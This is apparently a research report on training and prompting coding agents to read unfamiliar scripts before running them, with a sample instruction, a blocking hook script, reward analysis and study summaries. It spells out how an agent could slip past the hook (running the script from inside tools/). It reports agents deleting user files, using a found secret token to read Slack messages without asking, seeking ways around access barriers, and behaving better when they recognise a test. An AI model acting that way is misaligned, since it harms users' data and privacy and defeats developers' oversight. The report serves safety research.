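The instruction below is for the project with the `sweep` script. It would go in AGENTS.md, or in CLAUDE.md for Claude Code.

```
Before you first run a script in tools/, open it with the Read tool.
Find the lines that delete, overwrite, send or spend, and check the
default of every option you leave out. If the file changes, read it again.
```

If the script would do something the user didn't ask for, ask first.

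Running tools/sweep without --keep deletes every stored build.
Set --keep, and run the command with --preview first.
```

It has about 100 tokens and would cost roughly 0.3 cents to load and carry through 40 steps at Opus 4.8 prices. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The parts have different amounts of support:

| Clause | Basis |
|---|---|
| Before you first run a script in `tools/` | Evidence from Vercel and Orlanski and colleagues that specific instructions lead to more reading. Limiting it to private scripts is a judgement, since the break-even rule favours looking where harm is more likely |
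| Open it with the Read tool | Judgement. Private scripts are usually short, and `--help` may run them |
| Find the lines that delete, overwrite, send or spend | Judgement. Lin and colleagues' general warning had little effect, so the instruction names what to look for |
| Check the default of every option you leave out | Judgement, from the `sweep` example |
| If the file changes, read it again | Evidence from Xu and colleagues that agents repeat outdated calls, but no test of this remedy |
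| Ask first | Judgement, with some support from Li and colleagues' finding that safety rules usually reduced harm |
| Running `tools/sweep` without `--keep` deletes every stored build | Weak evidence from Microsoft's test, with five runs for each message |
| Set `--keep`, and run the command with `--preview` first | Microsoft's advice to follow a warning with the correct alternative. Adding the preview is a judgement |

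The matching rule for Claude Code on Linux is a short script. The developer registers it twice, to run after each use of the Read tool and before each shell command.

```bash
#!/bin/bash
call=$(cat)
log="/tmp/files-read-$(jq -r .session_id <<< "$call")"

# After a read: record the file's checksum
if [ "$(jq -r .tool_name <<< "$call")" = "Read" ]; then
  sha256sum < "$(jq -r .tool_input.file_path <<< "$call")" >> "$log"
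  exit 0
fi

# Before a command: check every script in tools/ that it mentions
cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR" || exit 2
for tool in $(jq -r .tool_input.command <<< "$call" |
              grep -oE 'tools/[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+'); do
  [ -f "$tool" ] || continue
  if ! grep -qsF "$(sha256sum < "$tool")" "$log"; then
    echo "Open $tool with the Read tool, then try again." >&2
    exit 2
  fi
done
exit 0
```

The first part records a checksum, a short code that changes whenever the file does. If someone edits `sweep`, the old checksum no longer matches and the agent has to read the script again. This check enforces the instruction's clause about changed files, and the same evidence supports both.

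The second part blocks any command that mentions an unread script in `tools/`, including a help request. Blocking help requests is a judgement based on the danger of running `--help` on private scripts. The blocking script exits with code 2 because code 1 wouldn't block the command. Its message includes instructions for proceeding, based on the judgement that an agent that sees only a refusal may keep retrying.

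An agent can easily bypass the rule, even by accident. `cd tools && ./sweep billing` runs the script without containing the text `tools/sweep`, so the hook allows it. Reading only the first few lines of a file counts as reading it. The hook also blocks harmless commands such as `git add tools/sweep` until the agent has opened the file. If `jq`, which extracts the fields, isn't installed, the hook allows every command. The developer should therefore test the hook by asking the agent to run a script it hasn't read.

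The developer can use the same hook to measure whether the instruction works. Anthropic already uses a hook to log how often its staff's agents use each skill. If the developer changes the second `exit 2` to a line that records the command and lets it run, the log will show which scripts agents ran without reading them first. The developer could then compare sessions with and without the instruction to estimate how much it changes how often agents in that project inspect scripts before first use.

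## Can training make inspection a habit that carries over to new tools?

Training can probably make inspection a habit that carries over to new tools, but this is an inference from related work. No published study appears to have trained agents to read about a tool before using it and then counted how often they do so with tools kept out of training. In the closest experiment, researchers trained models to try out tools before relying on them, and the training helped most with tools unlike those in the training data.

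Developers can train the habit in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example sessions, so developers can include sessions where an agent opens a tool's help text before its first command. The examples can come from a stronger model or, as *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) describes, from the model's own successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Examples can introduce the habit, but if reinforcement learning follows, the reward largely determines whether the model keeps it.

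### When skipping the look earns more

A simple reward for training an agent is

R = S − λL − DX,

where S is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, L is the number of looks, and X is 1 if the agent causes harm and 0 otherwise. λ is the penalty for each look, and D is the penalty for harm. Developers who want cheaper agents may penalise every step or token, which has the same effect as λ because a look uses both.

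Suppose an agent that skips the look succeeds with probability s₀ and causes harm with probability x₀, and that one look changes these to s₁ and x₁. Skipping earns more on average when

λ > (s₁ − s₀) + D(x₀ − x₁).

The right-hand side is the break-even penalty. The table gives it for four kinds of training task, with invented probabilities.

| Training task | Success without → with a look | Harm without → with a look | Break-even penalty |
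|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool | 99% → 99% | 0% → 0% | 0 |
| Tool with renamed options | 40% → 95% | 0% → 0% | 0.55 |
| Dangerous default, harm not scored (D = 0) | 95% → 95% | 30% → 3% | 0 |
| Dangerous default, harm scored (D = 1) | 95% → 95% | 30% → 3% | 0.27 |

The third row could describe training with `sweep`. If the task is to free disk space and the scoring software checks only the free space, an agent passes even if it deletes every build. Skipping the look is then the better policy even when the penalty per look is only 0.001. If the software also checks that the newest builds still exist, looking is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.27.

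If the penalty for looking is large enough, an agent earns less reward by looking even when doing so greatly improves its work. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a model factual questions and the option of looking up each answer. A lookup multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Looking up every answer instead of none raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but lowered the average reward from 0.226 to 0.213. At these accuracies, always looking would earn more than never looking only if each lookup preserved more than 39% of the reward (0.226 ÷ 0.578). Reading a help text costs a few cents, so a developer who wants agents to inspect tools should set a much smaller penalty.

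Some rewards indirectly discourage inspection. If the scoring software compares an agent's calls with a reference list that contains no help requests, a help request may count as a mistake. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem, where a model can raise its score for accurate tool calls by making fewer trial calls.

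### Reinforcement learning needs something to reinforce

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Ding et al. and Gao et al. both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs several attempts at the same task and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. When every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

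Gao and colleagues use groups of four attempts. If a model looks first in 13% of attempts, the rate at which Orlanski and colleagues' agents read a library's documentation unprompted, about 43% of groups will include at least one attempt where it does. If it looks first in 1% of attempts, only 4% of groups will. A developer can raise the starting rate with supervised examples. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) instead put demonstrations in the prompt during reinforcement learning and gradually removed them, which worked for web search and running code. A developer could try the same with an instruction to read about tools first, which already works well as a prompt.

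Harm also has to occur often enough in training for the agent to learn from it. If skipping inspection causes harm once in 500 uses, fewer than 1% of groups of four attempts that skip it will include a harmful one. If it causes harm in 30% of uses, 76% of groups will. Dangerous tools therefore need to appear far more often in training than in ordinary work.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) checks both conditions before training begins. One check compares the best possible policy that gathers information with the best single action an agent could take without asking anything. If the gap is close to zero, even the best policy gains almost nothing from gathering information, so training can't teach a useful habit. The other check tests whether the untrained model ever produces the behaviour. Both are cheap enough to run on a set of practice tools before paying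 for training.

### Practice tools that defeat memory

A model has no reason to read about a tool if the command it remembers works. Renaming the tool's options only partly solves this, because an old option name usually produces an error message, and the agent can learn to guess, read the error and try again. Wrong guesses do almost no harm in a practice environment that resets after every attempt, but the agent could bring the same habit to a real database.

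Changes to a tool are more useful for training when they produce no error. Suppose one version of `sweep` has a `--level` option for which 1 deletes only failed builds and 4 deletes everything, and another version reverses the scale. Both accept the same numbers, so a wrong guess produces no error. If the user wants to delete only failed builds and the two versions are equally common in training, an agent that guesses will be right about half the time, while one that reads the help text can be right every time. Xu and colleagues used this kind of paired design to test agents, and it should work for training too. The practice version should have no preview mode, or the agent could learn the scale from an exploratory call instead of the help text.

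The important fact should also appear in different places. If it is always in the help text, the agent may learn to run `--help` and stop, and it would then miss the deletion in `archive_users.py`. Some practice tools should reveal a destructive effect only in the source code or the README. Others should be safe, so that the agent doesn't learn to refuse or question every command it reads about.

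Training should include familiar tools because the agent needs to learn when to skip inspection. Suppose 90% of tasks use familiar tools and 10% use tools with renamed options, with the probabilities in the table. If the penalty is 0.02 each time an agent reads about a tool, an agent that reads about every tool gains an average of 0.035 per task over one that never reads. An agent that reads only about the tools with renamed options gains 0.053. Reinforcement learning can favour the selective agent only if something in the context, such as a private script's location, shows which tools are unfamiliar.

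### Rewarding the look or rewarding its result

A developer could give the agent a bonus each time it inspects a tool before first using it. The agent would quickly start inspecting more, but not necessarily in useful ways. With a bonus of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.01 for each inspection, it would gain 0.04 by opening any tool's help text, even if it printed only one line or ignored everything it read.

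Rewarding only the result avoids this, since an uninformative inspection earns nothing. But the signal is weaker, because a long session gets one score at the end, which doesn't show whether the inspection or one of fifty other steps made the difference. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews evidence from two earlier systems. In ToolRL, rewarding only the final outcome gave agents too little information to improve their choice of tools. EVO-RAG, which scored each search for relevance, redundancy and efficiency, searched less and answered better.

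A reward can also depend on how much there is left to learn. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), the training software had access to the hidden answer and to what each action would reveal, so it could calculate exactly what the agent's evidence supported after every step. It rewarded the agent for matching what a teacher using that calculation would do. The trained agent learned when to stop gathering evidence and commit to an answer, but it didn't choose more informative steps than the untrained model did. This suggests that teaching an agent when it has read enough about a tool may be easier than teaching it which file to open.

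The same method is practical for invented tools, because the developer knows exactly what each document reveals, but it would be hard to use on real ones. A simpler compromise is to give a small bonus only when the agent reads the lines containing the decisive fact before its first command, and a larger reward for the safe result. The final test should leave out the bonus, whichever reward the developer uses in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* follows this rule, so a method can't appear successful just because its training reward is easier to get.

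### Studies that train agents to gather information

Gao and colleagues come closest to training inspection. Their system, ToolMaster, teaches a model to make trial calls to its tools before starting the task. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the example sessions, which included trials and corrections of mistakes. The system used 1,500 requests for supervised training and 800 for reinforcement learning. The reward was one point for following the required format and one for a correct final answer, with no bonus for trials.

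Including trials and corrections in the training examples improved results on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use web services. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 66.4% after the full training, 61.5% when the examples left out the trials and corrections, and 43.4% with no training. Both training stages helped, since the score fell to 58.5% without the supervised examples and 59.7% without reinforcement learning.

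Gao and colleagues also tested the models on two benchmarks outside the training domain. On ToolHop, which requires chains of tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 16.7% to 37.4%. Much of that gain probably comes from general practice with tools, because two other training methods reached 32.5% and 34.0%. Sorting ToolHop's tools by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools gives better evidence that the habit carries over. On problems that needed at least one unfamiliar tool, ToolMaster gained more than the version trained without trials and corrections. That version also tended to choose tools that resembled its training data, while ToolMaster used similar and dissimilar tools about equally often.

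This suggests that a habit of investigating tools can carry over to new ones. But ToolMaster investigates tools by running them, which is the wrong habit for `sweep`. Gao and colleagues warn that its tendency to explore could be unsafe with tools that modify data, and they recommend sandboxes or other safeguards. A developer could adapt their method by replacing the trial calls in the examples with reads of help text and source code. The reward would also have to change, because giving full reward for any correct answer doesn't encourage an agent to read about a tool instead of trying it.

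Ding and colleagues studied whether training teaches an agent to judge when an inspection is worth its penalty. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to write code that loaded a data file whose format it couldn't see. It could run a small test to learn one detail, such as which character separated the columns, or guess the format and run its code. Filenames gave imperfect clues. Each test and each run reduced the final reward by an amount that varied between tasks.

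After reinforcement learning, the model ran at least one test before its code on every task, even when guessing carried little penalty. The untrained model already did this, so the result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning creates a habit of inspection. Training did reduce the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13, while accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.7%. The model may have kept testing first because it almost never guessed first during training and so had few guesses to learn from.

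The model adapted to the penalties once it received an estimate of how likely each format was. A small separate program estimated this from the filename and was right about 67% of the time. With these estimates, the trained model's average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The effect was much larger in a simple puzzle about finding a prize in one of three boxes, where an untrained model followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and 94% with them. The model could evidently reason about whether to look, but it didn't estimate its own uncertainty well. A harness could help with unfamiliar tools by giving the model relevant information, such as a notice that a script has changed since its last use. The 300 test tasks were new, but the agent used the same kinds of action as in training, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to new tools.

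Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a second model to judge an agent's next step before the agent takes it. A step is "critical" if it closes an important gap, "exploratory" if it meaningfully reduces uncertainty, and "noisy" if it is repetitive, irrelevant or mistaken. In the command-line data, 43.2% of steps were exploratory and 25.1% were noisy. The second model replaces noisy steps and leaves the others alone. Reading an unfamiliar tool's help text would presumably count as critical or exploratory, so the system would leave that step in place, whereas a penalty on every step would discourage it.

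Sun and colleagues then trained an agent on successful sessions that the second model had corrected, and tested the agent without that model. The table compares this agent with the untrained agent and with one trained on its own successful sessions.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on its own sessions | Trained on corrected sessions | Change in steps, untrained to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
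| BrowseComp (web research) | 40.9% | 43.2% | 45.4% | 56.2 → 39.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.1% | 40.8% | 43.4% | 83.1 → 69.2 |
| Doc2Repo (building software) | 42.8% | 46.1% | 48.6% | 78.1 → 89.8 |

The agent improved on all three benchmarks and took fewer steps on two of them, so better information gathering doesn't have to make sessions longer. The results don't show whether the agent read more documentation. All three benchmarks also resemble the training data, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to new tools.

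Training on successful sessions can teach an agent to skip inspection. An agent that ran `sweep` without reading about it and happened to choose the right options would also succeed, and its session could become a training example. Developers should filter sessions by what the agent read as well as by whether it succeeded.

### What developers' system cards measure

OpenAI and Anthropic describe work on destructive actions in their system cards, which are reports on how they trained and tested a model. But the tests with published details measure what agents do or cause, not whether they read about a tool before using it.

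OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across changes the user had made during the session. To train against this specific problem, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The accompanying test measures whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, which it can do either by reading carefully or by leaving the files alone.

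Such training may not prevent other kinds of damage. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol acted destructively in 0.019% of internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining several cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Sottiaux said that, most often, the model had tried to redefine the variable that holds the home folder's location, then deleted the real folder by mistake. This error involved no conflicting edits, so a model could make it even after learning the earlier lesson perfectly.

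OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra more broadly, to take care with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI then tested the model in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, where every task had a safe solution.

| Test condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, no approval policy in the prompt | 18.8% | 3.4% |
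| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's, as we would expect if training had made Astra's caution less dependent on the prompt. But Astra differs from Sol in many other ways. OpenAI also doesn't report how often either model investigated before acting, and a model that guessed correctly would score the same as one that checked.

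Another OpenAI test measures whether agents heed the warnings they find. Each run begins just after an agent has met a barrier, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so the improvement is some evidence that respect for warnings carries over to new situations. Because the agent has already met the barrier, the test doesn't measure whether it would look for warnings on its own.

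Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists two tests of destructive actions, one in a simulated environment and one that reruns parts of real Claude Code sessions. Their titles mention destructiveness, not whether the model checks before acting. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are wrong. Inspection can't prevent that kind of harm, because the agent isn't missing any information.

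### Reading that informs nothing

Training can produce an agent that opens documentation out of habit without using what it reads. This is likely when the agent is rewarded just for looking, or when it is trained on supervised examples in which the agent reads a help text and then runs the command it would have run anyway. Developers can test for this by changing one important line in a help text, such as the direction of the `--level` scale, and seeing whether the agent's next command changes.

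A penalty for repetition removes some wasted reading. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a step returns a result the agent has already seen in that session. An agent that opened the same help text five times would be penalized four times. But it could still read about every familiar tool once without a penalty. The penalty would also discourage an agent from rereading a warning just before a dangerous command, even though rereading is sensible in a long session. A developer could exempt rereading that happens after the harness has compressed the conversation.

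Agents can also look in places they shouldn't. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol but more for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It opened a running service's settings, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. No evidence links this behaviour to training in inspection, but a reward for finding information could encourage similar behaviour. The reward should therefore cover only documents the agent has permission to read.

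### Caution that appears only in tests

An agent might learn to read about tools only in situations that resemble its training. If every dangerous practice tool is a short script in an otherwise empty folder, the agent could come to rely on those features to prompt it to read. It would then do well in similar tests but run `sweep` in a busy project without reading about it first.

Models may also recognise tests more generally. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour there, because Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In separate tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates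 models for deception, Astra expressed such awareness in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by using ordinary sessions, rather than tests, to count how often agents inspect a tool before first using it. A hook could record each time an agent runs a script it hasn't read, without changing what the agent sees. Placing dangerous practice tools inside long, ordinary-looking tasks may also help, although nobody appears to have tested this for tool inspection.

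### How to test whether the habit transfers

A test of transfer should keep whole kinds of tools out of training, not just individual tools. An agent that has practised with fifty deletion scripts may inspect a fifty-first but not know to check whether a script sends emails.

| Kept out of training | Question it answers | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Does the agent look when the request is new? | Ding and colleagues, for testing file formats |
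| Tools | Does it look when the tool is new? | Gao and colleagues, for trial calls |
| Kinds of harm | Does it notice effects it has never practised with? | OpenAI's test of barriers, for heeding warnings only |
| Places to look | Does it open the source if the help text is silent? | No direct study known |

Liu and colleagues propose an experiment to show which part of the habit an agent has learned: recognising that the evidence is inadequate, choosing a suitable action or using the result. One group of agents would be told which action to take, while another could take the same action but wouldn't be told when. If agents used new tools safely in 90% of runs when told to read the source code and 50% when left alone, failing to read the code would explain the 40-point gap. Failing to use what they read would explain the 10% of runs that were still unsafe when agents were told to read it.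 Successful training should narrow the gap on tools the agents weren't trained on.

The experiment would need only about 100 first uses of new tools in each group, ideally from separate sessions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the first-use inspection rate from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in rare accidents would take far more uses, so the practice tools would again have to be more dangerous than ordinary ones. Researchers should also count how often the trained agents read about familiar tools such as `ls`, because a model that reads about every tool could reach a perfect first-use rate without having learned when to inspect.
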